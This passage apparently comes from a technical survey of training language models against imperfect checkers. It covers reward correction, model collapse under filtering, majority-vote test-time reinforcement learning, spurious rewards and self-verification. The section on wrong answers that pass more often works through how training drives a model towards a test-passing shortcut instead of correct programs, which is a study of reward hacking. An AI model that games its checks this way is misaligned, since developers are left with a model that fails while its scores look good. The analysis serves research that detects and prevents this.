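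The theory also predicts the size of the changes less well than their direction. In the theory, the speed of learning is proportional to J, so a J of −0.1 should have lowered accuracy several times more slowly than a J of 0.3 raised it. Instead, accuracy collapsed almost to zero. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing model may write longer answers, some of which exceed the length limit and automatically receive no reward. That would add false rejections and lower J further.

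These runs had no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Adding one makes the final accuracy depend on the noise, because the model settles where the reward and the penalty balance. Suppose the model starts at 50%, and the penalty is just strong enough that training with a perfect checker levels off at 93%. With the same penalty, training with the 70%/40% checker levels off at about 76%, according to Rad and colleagues' equation for this case. The noisy checker still provides enough information for the model to reach 93%, but the penalty would have to be about a sixth as strong.

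### Correcting the reward

If a developer knows how often the checker errs, it may seem possible to undo the errors. Cai and colleagues propose two ways. The first replaces the reward r, which is 1 or 0, with

(r − P(accepts a wrong answer)) / J.

With the 70%/40% checker, an accepted answer gets a reward of 2 and a rejected one gets about −1.33. Correct answers then average 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1.33 = 1, and wrong ones average 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1.33 = 0, the same as with a perfect checker. However, individual rewards vary more, and the variation grows as J approaches zero.

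The other method requires only the share of correct answers that the checker rejects, here 30%. Accepted answers get a reward of 0.3 and rejected ones get −0.7. The average reward is then 0 for correct answers and −0.3 for wrong ones, so on average training penalizes only wrong answers, making them less likely.

Both methods only shift and stretch the original reward, so they add no information about which answers are correct. Cai and colleagues point out that GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel these changes, so they left it out of the corrected runs. Under their assumptions, the uncorrected reward also moves the model in the right direction on average. Any gain should therefore come from how the reward interacts with other parts of the training, such as the penalty for moving away from the starting model, limits on the size of each step, or the missing division itself.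 Training on the uncorrected reward without that division would have helped to separate these explanations.

The gains were still large. In one experiment, Cai and colleagues made the checker accept 10% of wrong answers and reject 20% of correct ones. On six sets of mathematics problems, models trained with either correction generally did better than those trained on noisy rewards without correction, and came close to those trained on clean rewards. Uncorrected training also lowered a small Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 60.7% to 50.0%, while the corrected versions stayed near 61%.

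Another experiment conflicts with the idea that noise only causes delay. The checker accepted 20% of wrong answers, and it rejected 5% of correct answers in standard formats and 45% of those in unusual ones. J was therefore positive for both kinds of format, at 0.75 and 0.35. Yet training without corrections lowered the average score of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters from 20.3% to 17.6%. With the corrections, the model reached 31.2% and 31.9%.

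Here the verdict depended only on the text of the solution, so checking the same solution again would have repeated the same mistake. But the experiment doesn't show whether this caused the decline. Cai and colleagues also used a different task and a penalty for moving away from the starting model. According to Rad and colleagues' equations, a penalty alone shouldn't push accuracy below where it started, so their theory leaves something out.

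Cai and colleagues then used real checkers with no added noise. In the table, "appeals" means that a small language model re-examined a sample of the answers the rule-based checker had rejected and could overturn the rejection. The last column adds the second correction, using the rate of false rejections estimated from these appeals. The figures are average accuracy on the six sets of problems.

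| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Language model as checker | Rules and appeals | Rules, appeals and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

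Training with the rule-based checker worked better than training with the language model in every case, and the Llama model trained on a language model's judgments got worse. Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, whereas language models tend to accept wrong ones, so this fits the evidence from Python that false acceptances do more harm. On their own, appeals helped only one of the four models. Perhaps some wrong answers were accepted on appeal, so that appeals removed false rejections but added false acceptances.

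### When a wrong answer passes more often than a correct one

Rad and colleagues' prediction of full accuracy depends on their assumption that the checker accepts every kind of wrong answer equally often. Real checkers seldom do. Suppose a set of tests uses small inputs and a strict time limit. Only 70% of correct programs pass, because the rest are too slow. A quick shortcut that fails on large inputs passes 94% of the time, and other wrong programs pass 34% of the time. If one in ten wrong programs uses the shortcut, the tests accept 40% of wrong programs overall, and J is 0.3, as before.

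The reward is now highest for a model that always uses the shortcut. How close training comes to that depends on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a penalty of weight β, the fully trained model writes each kind of program with a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^(pass rate/β).

A model that starts out right half the time would change as follows.

| Penalty β | Correct programs | Shortcut | Other wrong programs | Share passing the tests |
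|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 5% | 45% | 55% |
| 0.2 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 72% |
| 0.1 | 47% | 52% | 1% | 82% |
| 0.05 | 8% | 92% | almost 0% | 92% |

Weak training helps because it removes the ordinary mistakes. Stronger training replaces correct programs with ones that use the shortcut, while the pass rate keeps rising, much as a reward model's scores kept rising while the summaries got worse. By the third row, nearly all the remaining wrong programs use the shortcut, so the tests accept about 93% of wrong programs, and J has fallen from 0.3 to −0.23.

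Rad and colleagues allow for error rates that change during training, and say their equation gives the direction of learning at each moment. But one measurement of J before training can't show that accuracy will keep rising. A developer would have to measure J again on the trained model's answers and look separately at each kind of wrong answer that is becoming more common. In the long run, the average matters less than whether the model can find a wrong answer that the checker accepts more often than any correct one.

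Correcting the reward does not help here, because the shortcut still earns the most. With the average rates of 70% and 40%, Cai and colleagues' first method gives correct programs an average reward of 1, ordinary wrong ones −0.2 and the shortcut 1.8. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that some bias remains after the correction if the checker responds to features of an answer other than its correctness and the model can produce those features more or less often. They suggest testing whether superficial features predict the checker's verdicts, and improving the checker if they do.

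### Filtering answers to train a new model

A checker can also select training data. A model answers many questions, the checker discards some of the answers, and a new model learns to imitate the rest. Without the checker, this can cause model collapse, in which models get worse as they train on the output of earlier models. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) examines how good a checker has to be to prevent collapse. It uses the term for any case in which the new model performs worse than the one that generated its training data.

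In their theory, questions have two possible answers and the first model is wrong with probability p. The checker keeps a correct answer with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. With unlimited data and some technical conditions, the new model becomes perfectly accurate if p is below

p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

and always wrong if p is above it. The threshold is the point at which the retained data contain as many wrong answers as correct ones, that is, where (1 − p)φ = pψ. The new model in effect takes a majority vote over the retained answers.

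With no checking, p* is 0.5, because the majority of answers decides the vote. A perfect checker raises p* to 1, and the 70%/40% checker raises it to about 0.64. If the first model is wrong 60% of the time, 28% of its answers are correct and retained by this checker, while 24% are wrong and retained, so the new model learns the right rule. If the first model is wrong 70% of the time, 21% are correct and retained, while 28% are wrong and retained, so the new model learns the opposite rule.

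With unlimited data, the change at p* is abrupt. In simulations with limited data, Feng and colleagues found that results improved gradually as the checker improved. One checker separated two classes with a line tilted 15 degrees from the correct one. With this checker, training on about 10,000 retained examples produced a better model than training on more. More data reduces random error, but it also makes the model follow the tilted line more closely.

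Feng and colleagues next tried a harder task, in which a small transformer predicted the eigenvalues of a matrix, a set of numbers that describe how it stretches space. The transformer had learned from 200,000 solved examples. When it gave its most likely answer, it came within 1% of the correct values for 20.2% of matrices. They then had it produce 50 candidate answers for each matrix. At least one candidate was correct for 60.4% of matrices, but the one the model rated most likely was correct for only 19.2%. The model could produce correct answers to many more problems than it solved with its most likely answer, but it lacked a way to pick them out.

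Feng and colleagues tested what a checker could add by having the transformer label up to 10 million new matrices with its most likely answers, then training new transformers on these labels. With no checking, the new model was worse than the old one, despite having 50 times as many examples. With a perfect checker, accuracy nearly doubled. They also tried checkers that kept every correct answer and a fixed share of the wrong ones. The new model overtook the old one at a p* of about 0.65, where the checker kept about 54% of wrong answers and only about a third of the retained answers were correct.

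Feng and colleagues' theory predicts that this turning point will be close to the first model's error rate, which was about 80%, or 0.8. They say their result agrees, but the checker could be worse than predicted and still help. One likely reason is that a matrix can have countless wrong answers, so mistakes are spread across many answers instead of all falling on the same one, as they do when there are only two options. Networks trained on badly mislabelled digits benefited in the same way.

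### Why a stronger model can be a worse selector

Most tasks have no exact checker, so a developer might use the strongest model available instead. Feng and colleagues tested this with 307,000 news articles that had professional summaries. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 on an eighth of the articles and had it summarise all of them. They then selected some of its summaries in different ways and trained new copies of Llama-2 on the selections.

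They scored summaries against the professional ones with ROUGE-1, the single-word version of ROUGE. Selecting the summaries with the highest scores worked best. A new model trained on only the top eighth outscored one trained on all the professional summaries. But this selection used the professional summaries, so it supplied information that the first model lacked.

Feng and colleagues trained another set of models on summaries selected by Llama-3, a newer model that writes better summaries by the same measure. These models did about as well as models trained on a random selection. Selecting by Llama-2's own confidence worked better than both selection methods. The researchers had estimated p* for each method beforehand, and these estimates correctly predicted the order.

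They explain that p* depends on both how good the selector is at the task and how its errors relate to those of the model that wrote the answers. The result may also depend on how they used Llama-3. They kept the summaries to which it gave the highest probability, which measures how closely a summary resembles what Llama-3 would have written, rather than asking it to judge them. A model that writes good summaries may still be poor at selecting them this way. The result is therefore a reason not to choose a checker by its ability to do the task, but it doesn't show how well Llama-3 would have done if asked to compare summaries. A developer with some correctly labelled examples could estimate φ and ψ and use them to choose between checkers before training.

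### Retraining again and again

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies repeated retraining, where each new model trains only on the filtered output of the one before. The checker has its own estimate and accepts answers close enough to it. The paper proves that, for a simple statistical model and with enough data in later rounds, retraining converges to the checker's estimate from any starting point, even if that estimate is wrong.

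The simplest case has a single number to learn. Let the true value be 1.0, and let the checker be centred on 1.2. The model generates values that vary around its current estimate with a standard deviation of 1. The checker accepts any value between 0.2 and 2.2, and the average of the accepted values becomes the new estimate. If the first estimate is 0.5, the checker discards many of the low values and few of the high ones, so the average rises. With unlimited values in each round, two models would develop like this:

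| Round | Model A's estimate | Error | Model B's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.17 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 1.14 | 0.14 | 1.19 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 1.18 | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.20 |
| Eventually | 1.20 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.20 |

With the same checker, model A ends better than it began and model B ends worse. Model A's estimate passes through the right answer on the way, but its developer cannot know to stop there. A stricter checker would not help, because strictness changes how fast the estimate moves but not where it ends. If the checker accepted only values between 0.7 and 1.7, model A's estimate would reach 1.14 in one round and then continue to 1.2.

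A biased checker can therefore still help a model whose own error is larger than the checker's. A model trained on little real data often has such a large error, because its estimate depends heavily on which examples it got. Filtering reduces this random error but adds some of the checker's systematic error, and Yi and colleagues work out when the reduction outweighs the added error for a single round.

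The predictions were tested on simulated data with eight unknown numbers to estimate. A single round of retraining, which started from 100 real examples and added 800 filtered ones, reduced the error when the checker's bias was small and increased it when the bias was large. Over 60 rounds with a biased checker, the estimates moved away from the true values and to the checker's values, and this happened sooner when the checker was stricter. With an unbiased checker, the error stayed lower than it did when retraining without a checker.

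The next experiment used images of handwritten digits. The first image generator was trained on only 500 real digits. The checker, a second network trained to tell real digits from generated ones, kept the tenth of each digit's images that it rated most realistic. Without a checker, the images degenerated over 40 rounds. With the best checker, they improved quickly and then levelled off at a score of 21.17 on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better. A model trained directly on all 60,000 real digits scored 17.56.

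The improvement drew on that checker's own training on all 60,000 digits. The generating model was never trained on those images, but the checker's accept/reject decisions passed on some of what it had learned from them. Checkers trained on fewer real digits brought smaller gains, and with weak ones image quality levelled off early or got worse. Yi and colleagues think that even the best checker rejected too many of the digits that were hard to generate, which left later models with less variety to learn from.

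The experiment on news summaries used a small language model with 135 million parameters and ran for 15 rounds, each time keeping the 12.5% of the model's summaries with the highest ROUGE-1 scores. The model improved for several rounds and then levelled off, while a model retrained without filtering fluctuated around its starting score. The same professional summaries were used for both selection and final scoring, so this experiment does not show what a biased checker would do to a language model. The theorem and the simulated data therefore clearly support the claim that models drift towards a checker's errors, while the image results support it more weakly.

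### Why the predictions differ

The four papers can lead to different predictions for the same checker. For example, the checker that accepts 70% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones could be used with a model that is right 30% of the time on yes-or-no questions. Rad and colleagues' equation predicts that the model will rise to full accuracy, because J is positive. But Feng and colleagues' theorem predicts that a new model trained on the accepted answers will always be wrong, because the original model's error rate of 70% is above the threshold of 64%.

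The difference comes from when the model settles on one answer. In Feng and colleagues' theory, the new model adopts the most common retained answer after one round, when only 43% of the retained answers are correct. The model could instead reproduce the retained answers in proportion to their frequency, as a language model does at a sampling temperature of 1. If the filtering is then repeated, each round multiplies the ratio of correct to wrong answers by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75. Accuracy rises from 30% to 43%, then to 57% and 70%, and continues towards 100%, as Rad and colleagues predict. A developer with a noisy checker and a poor model would therefore do better to keep the variety in the model's answers for several rounds than to sample its most likely answer immediately.

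Yi and colleagues reach a less hopeful conclusion because their checker's mistakes depend on what the answer is, not only on whether it is right. In the one-number example, it accepts 68.3% of the values from a model centred on 1.2 and 67.3% of those from a model centred on the truth. Over enough rounds, this difference of one percentage point moves the model all the way to the wrong value. Rad and colleagues' assumption rules out any difference in how often the checker accepts different wrong answers. In their theory, a checker can be wrong about most of the answers it accepts and still eventually produce a model that makes no mistakes.

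Cai and colleagues' experiments come closest to ordinary use, since some of them involved real checkers whose errors depended on content. But they trained for only one pass through the data, which is too short to show where accuracy would settle. A more decisive test would train a model against a fixed, incomplete set of programming tests until its accuracy stopped changing. A much fuller set would be used to record which wrong programs were passing. Accuracy should approach that of a model trained on the fuller set unless some wrong program passed more often than the correct ones, in which case it should eventually fall, however high J was at the start.

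## Models trained on their own judgements

Even an incomplete set of programming tests gives a model information from outside itself. Some researchers have tried to train a model only on its own judgements of its answers. This is usually called self-improvement, but the term is also used more broadly. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any training loop that runs without people, including loops with an outside checker or a separate teacher. It is therefore worth checking where the information came from whenever a paper claims self-improvement.

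If there really is no outside source of information, the data-processing inequality implies that the model can't learn facts that neither it nor the questions contain. The model may still become more accurate, because a base model often has abilities that its ordinary answers don't show.

### Rewarding the most common answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the questions it has to answer, without their solutions. It works like this:

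1. The model writes 64 answers to a question.
2. A program extracts the final result from each answer and finds the most common one.
3. Half of the answers go into training. Those that give the most common result earn a reward of 1, and the others earn 0.
4. GRPO makes the rewarded answers more likely. The improved model then answers the questions again, and the next vote replaces the old one.

This is the same kind of vote that let chess models play better at a low temperature, but here the model also trains on the result. The table shows the share of single answers that were correct before and after training. AIME 2024 and MATH-500 are sets of math problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

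| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 46.7% → 83.4% | 12.9% → 40.2% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% → 63.7% | 4.6% → 10.0% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.3% → 89.3% | 26.9% → 46.7% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

Most models improved a good deal in mathematics and less in science. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each extra correct answer adds more than three points to the score. Zuo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the correct answers to MATH-500, which worked only slightly better than training on the majority answers.

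### How training can beat the original vote

On AMC, another set of competition problems, single answers from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored more than 20 points higher after training than the model's original majority vote among 16 answers. If the model had learned only to repeat its original majority answers, it would have matched the original vote's score.

Zuo and colleagues offer two main reasons. The votes improve as the model does, and the rewards can be right even when the majority answer is wrong. If the correct answer is 15 and the majority answer is 12, then answers of 7, 9 and 20 still correctly get a reward of zero. On AIME 2024, the first votes were right for only 37% of the problems, but 92% of the rewards were right because the model's wrong answers varied widely.

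That 92% does not guarantee useful feedback, because most rewards can be right even when they favour a wrong answer. Suppose 10% of the answers to a problem are correct, 16% share a popular mistake, and the rest are scattered. The vote picks the popular mistake, so 74% of the rewards are right, but only wrong answers earn a reward. J, the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong ones accepted, is about −0.18 here, so training makes the mistake more common. On the same problem, a checker that gave every answer a zero would be right 90% of the time but would teach the model nothing.

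The gains beyond the original vote more likely come from problems where the vote was right. Suppose one method solves two problems. On the first, it produces 40% of the model's answers, and no wrong answer is as common. On the second, it produces 25%, and a popular mistake produces 30%. If training on the first problem makes the model use the method more often in general, the method may overtake the mistake on the second, and the next vote will be right. Zuo and colleagues found that training on one set of problems raised scores on other sets, which fits this account.

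Some of the gain may also have little to do with mathematics. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 32.5% of the second-hardest group. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, it solved 71.2% of the easiest problems in an average of 624 tokens. A model that does worse on easy problems than on hard ones is probably failing for reasons other than the difficulty of the mathematics, such as reaching the token limit before it gives an answer. Rewarding agreement would discourage such unfinished answers, regardless of how much mathematics the model knew.

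### When the popular answer is wrong

Suppose 40% of a model's answers to a problem share a mistake, 30% are correct and 30% are scattered, and each round of training doubles the odds of the most common answer. Over three rounds, the mistake grows to 57%, then 73%, then 84%, while the correct answer shrinks to 8%. If the mistake and the correct answer swapped starting shares, the correct answer would grow to 84% instead. The model becomes equally consistent in both cases, so a developer without the solutions can't tell them apart. Repeated retraining against a biased checker also ends at one answer, the one the checker scores highest, but here the model ends at whichever answer it gave most often at the start.

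*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this failure, in which a popular wrong answer earns rewards and gains votes in each round. It proposes checking answers with a tool before counting them, which brings back outside information. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) instead accepts a majority answer only when agreement meets strict criteria, because votes amplify noise when agreement is weak. This helps with close votes but not with a mistake that most answers share. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the majority may reflect such a systematic error on complex problems.

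Random error also affects close votes. If a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and its most common mistake 30% of the time, a vote among 64 answers picks the correct one only about 80% of the time. With 640 answers, that rises to more than 99%.

Zuo and colleagues expected the method to fail when the model knows too little about the task. On MATH-500, the smaller model gained 45 points on the easiest problems and 17 on the hardest. Poor training settings also caused failures, in which the model's answers stayed as scattered as at the start. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers had documented several such failures but had no formal account of when majority-vote labels are reliable.

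### Random rewards that raised scores

Another experiment makes it harder to say what a vote contributes. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but assigned the rewards entirely at random. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Shao and colleagues also tried several other rewards:

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
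|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| Answers that matched a wrong label | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (random) | 21.4 |
| Answers in the right format | 13.8 |

A random reward contains no information about which answers are right, so the improvement must have had another source. Rewards that improved Qwen often did not improve Llama 3 or OLMo 2, which belong to other model families.

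Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, a rule in GRPO that stops an update from pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set fraction. If that fraction is 20%, a token with a probability of 2% can rise to 2.4% or fall to 1.6% before clipping applies. A token with a probability of 85% reaches its lower limit at 68%, but it can never reach its upper limit, which would be 102%. So even if random rewards push this token up and down equally often, clipping blocks more of the downward pushes. Likely tokens therefore tend to become more likely, which strengthens the model's existing habits.

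One such habit in the Qwen models was to reason by writing code without running it. They did this in 65% of answers before training and in more than 90% after training with spurious rewards. If a model's answers are usually better when it does this, strengthening the habit raises its score. The same process would lower the score of a model whose most common habits make its answers worse.

### Memorised problems and poor baselines

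A simpler explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On problems released in May 2025, after the Qwen model, neither model reproduced the rest of any problem, and Qwen answered 2% correctly.

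Wu and colleagues then wrote a program that generates long arithmetic problems at random, so that no model could have memorised them. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems, correct rewards steadily improved it. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. Rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. They conclude that spurious rewards had only helped Qwen recall memorised answers.

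The arithmetic test doesn't quite establish this, because long sums differ from MATH-500 problems in other ways besides being new to the model. For example, a habit of reasoning in code might help with problems stated in words but not with sums. Better evidence comes from AIME 2025, a set of competition problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could not complete from the first 60% of their text. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy rewards, most of the gains from random rewards disappeared on these problems.

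The baseline was also a problem, because the Qwen base models do much worse on MATH-500 when the question comes in their official chat format, which was not in their pretraining data. Wu and colleagues found that much of the apparent gain from training only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B up to the score it already had without that format. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to the original experiment, reports a prompt that improved the same model's score by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several papers on reinforcement learning, including this one, with official or standardised results for the same models. They argue that training should at least improve a model's score more than putting a few examples in the prompt does.

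Researchers still disagree about how the effect works. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the Qwen network's internals and argues that spurious rewards switch it from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2026) agrees that clipping makes a model more confident, but finds that confidence alone does not improve it. It also proposes how spurious rewards could help even on tests the model has not seen. *Checking the Checkers* also reports evidence that the clipping effect is too small to matter and that some models outside the Qwen family gain as well. It describes the question as open because the experiments differ in their prompts, models and clipping.

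*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to find out what a model can already do. One experiment replaced the questions with meaningless tokens. The results of training differed sharply depending on whether the prompt still included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The prompt and the starting model therefore shaped what was learned, even though the reward contained no information.

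A gain after fine-tuning does not have to come from information in the feedback. To measure what the feedback contributed, researchers have to compare the gain with those from random rewards and from a well-chosen prompt, using fresh test problems and more than one family of models. In Shao and colleagues' comparison, majority voting beat random rewards by only about six points, so most of its gain on this model and this test would have come without a vote. The vote seems to have contributed more in Llama-3.1-8B. That model gained 15 points on MATH-500 in Zuo and colleagues' experiment, while Wu and colleagues found that random rewards did little for it or harmed it.

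### Labels that fit together

A vote treats each question separately, but answers to different questions can support or contradict one another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) uses these connections to label a whole set of examples without human help. Its method, internal coherence maximisation, searches for labels that don't contradict each other and where the model can easily predict each one from the others.

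Suppose a model has to label three statements: Ann is taller than Bea, Bea is taller than Cat, and Cat is taller than Ann. It gives them probabilities of 80%, 80% and 55% of being true. If it judged each statement separately, it would label all three true, which is impossible. The most likely possible combination is that the first two are true and the third is false, with a score of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.45 ≈ 0.29. The next best scores 0.09. Considering the statements together has corrected a judgement that the model was unsure about.

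For large datasets, the procedure starts with the model's own labels and removes the contradictions. It then divides the examples into groups, putting any that could contradict each other in the same group. For each group, it trains a copy of the model on the labels of all the other groups and uses that copy to relabel the group. After removing any new contradictions, it trains the model on the updated labels and starts again. A mistake that fits no pattern tends to disappear, because nothing in the other groups' labels would lead a copy to repeat it.

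*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that this method, debate and power sampling have all matched fine-tuning on correct labels. Human labels usually contain some mistakes, so a method that matches fine-tuning on correct labels could well do better than fine-tuning on human ones. But the paper notes that only the final stage is unsupervised. The model has already learned what true statements have in common from pretraining on an enormous amount of human text. In the paper's theory, the pretrained model is a prior, a starting estimate of how plausible each set of labels is, and the search picks the most plausible set.

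The search can therefore go wrong in two ways. First, it can settle on labels that are consistent with each other but false. A misconception that runs through the pretraining data will be easy to predict from related misconceptions, so the procedure will keep it. Second, the search can miss a distinction that matters to the developer but that the model's training didn't cover. Suppose a manager wants to know which job applicants she would personally like. Nothing in the model's training describes her taste, so the search will settle on some other consistent pattern, such as which applicants are better qualified. A few labels from her would supply the missing information, but more searching would not.

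### Measuring the gap

A model can learn from its own verdicts only if it is better at judging answers than at writing them. *Mind the Gap* (2024) measured this difference, the generation–verification gap, by having models answer the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, score their own answers and keep the high-scoring ones. The gap is positive if the kept answers are better overall than the full set and negative if they are worse. The table gives relative gaps for the Qwen-1.5 family of models.

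| Parameters | Multiple-choice verdict | Yes-or-no verdict after written reasoning | All methods combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | −1.62% | −0.07% | −1.42% |
| 1.8 billion | 2.36% | 1.04% | 2.14% |
| 4 billion | 4.55% | 2.26% | 4.90% |
| 7 billion | 7.46% | 3.98% | 9.12% |
| 14 billion | −6.09% | 1.79% | −5.60% |
| 32 billion | −2.30% | 3.07% | −2.00% |
| 72 billion | 4.61% | 3.43% | 6.07% |

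The smallest model could not improve its answers by using its own verdicts. Among the larger models, size was a poor predictor of how much a model could gain. The 14-billion-parameter model would have made its answers worse by selecting them with multiple-choice verdicts, but better if it had reasoned before giving each verdict. Combining all the methods didn't help it, because the bad verdicts outweighed the good ones. How much of a model's own information a developer could use therefore depended on how she asked for its verdicts.

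### Why improvement levels off

As a model learns from its verdicts, its answers catch up with its judgement, and there is less left to learn. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe this with two quantities. U_s is the model's average uncertainty about its ordinary answers, and U_v is its average uncertainty about the answers it selects as best. Lower values are meant to be better. Both fall at rates that depend on the gap between them:

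dU_s/dt = −α · E

dU_v/dt = −β · E, where E ≈ k(U_s − U_v) − b.

The constants α, β, k and b come from fitting the equations to a training run. If α is larger than β, the gap closes exponentially and U_s approaches

U_s(start) − α/(α − β) · [U_s(start) − U_v(start) − b/k].

Suppose U_s starts at 1.0, U_v starts at 0.8, and b = 0. If training doesn't improve the model's judgement (β = 0), U_s stops at 0.8, the starting value of U_v. If the model's judgement improves half as fast as its answers, U_s and U_v both end at 0.6. So in this theory, a model can pass the level of its original judgement only if its judgement improves too.

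Sun and colleagues found that the curves for several models and datasets did level off exponentially. Their equations describe the shape of the curves better than they explain the height. They measure improvement as a fall in uncertainty, so a model that grows more confident in a wrong answer counts as improving. The selection step also discards answers with low scores and then picks the one the model finds most probable for its length, so the selected answers will almost always have lower uncertainty. And if U_s starts at 1.2 instead of 1.0, the equations predict that it will end at 0.4 instead of 0.6. This would mean that a model with worse answers and the same judgement ends up better, which is hard to believe.

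Sun and colleagues also let the model use limited help from a stronger model when judging. This improved the final result, and it hardly mattered whether the help came early or late in training.

### Puzzles with more people

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's own verdicts with correct ones on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The model has to work out from people's statements who is which. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, and adding people makes it harder. There are four possible answers with two people and 256 with eight.

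The main model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, wrote eight solutions to each puzzle and judged each solution 16 times. Solutions it approved at least 60% of the time counted as good, those it rejected at least 60% of the time counted as bad, and the rest were left out. Direct preference optimisation then trained the model to prefer the good ones. All the training in this table used puzzles with two or three people.

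| Training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 31.0% | 10.3% | 31.0% |
| One round on its own verdicts | 70.9% | 45.4% | 17.5% | 40.7% |
| Three rounds on its own verdicts | 75.2% | 49.6% | 19.7% | 44.1% |
| One round on correct verdicts | 78.4% | 52.6% | 21.4% | 46.6% |
| One round on its own, then one on correct verdicts | 82.4% | 58.6% | 30.2% | 53.2% |

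The model improved without any outside feedback, even on puzzles larger than those it had practised on. But it never solved much more than 20% of the largest puzzles this way, even after repeating the training or practising on puzzles with four or five people. One round of training with correct verdicts raised that to 30%. Qi and colleagues conclude that a model of this size can't supply the feedback it would need to solve puzzles with six to eight people. They did not train it on puzzles of that size, so the experiment shows how far practice on easier puzzles carries over. It doesn't show how much the model would have learned from its own verdicts on the hardest ones.

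The model's own verdicts were still useful. When it trained first on small puzzles with its own verdicts and then on medium ones with correct verdicts, it solved 53.3% of all puzzles, the same as with correct verdicts in both rounds. A single round of outside feedback therefore provided most of the information that the model could not supply for itself.

A model's ability to judge explains much of the difference between large and small models. Shown 50 correct and 50 wrong solutions, the 4-billion-parameter model accepted 26 of the correct ones and 21 of the wrong ones, a J of 0.10. After one round of training, it accepted 31 correct and 9 wrong solutions, and J rose to 0.44. Training it to solve puzzles had also made it a better judge, as Sun and colleagues' theory requires. Before training, a 1-billion-parameter model accepted 16 correct and 15 wrong solutions, a J of 0.02. Its overall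 accuracy rose from 7.8% to 8.4% at best, and some settings lowered it.

A larger model, with 12 billion parameters, came closest to doing as well on its own as it did with correct verdicts. It did best when it commented on its own solutions, revised them, and trained on pairs of a rejected solution and its approved revision. This raised its accuracy from 47.5% to 52.8%, compared with 53.6% when it trained on correct verdicts. A different model, Qwen2.5-7B, gained only 2 points from its own verdicts, compared with 13 from correct ones.

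Revision is risky for models that judge their own solutions poorly. In 100 attempts by the 4-billion-parameter model, one round of revision corrected 27 wrong solutions and spoiled 12 correct ones. The smallest model corrected and spoiled nearly equal numbers of solutions.

The share of puzzles that the 4-billion-parameter model solved at least once in 32 attempts stayed at about 78% throughout training, so the model improved mostly by becoming more likely to give solutions it could already find. It gained less from training on its judgements of open-ended questions, where its verdicts were probably less reliable. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 75.8% to 77.4%, and its score on GSM8K did not rise.

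Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) see the same pattern in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers. They rank sources of feedback from formal proof checkers down to a model's unaided judgement of its own work, and observe that researchers have demonstrated stronger improvement with stronger sources.

### Checkers taught with reference solutions

A model that can't find the mistake in a solution may find it easily by comparing the solution with a correct one. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, use this to train a better checker. They run two copies of the same model. One sees a problem, an attempted solution and a reference solution, and writes a verdict and comments. The other sees only the problem and the attempt, and learns to write what the first one would have written. It also gets a reward for correct verdicts.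 Once trained, the checker works without reference solutions.

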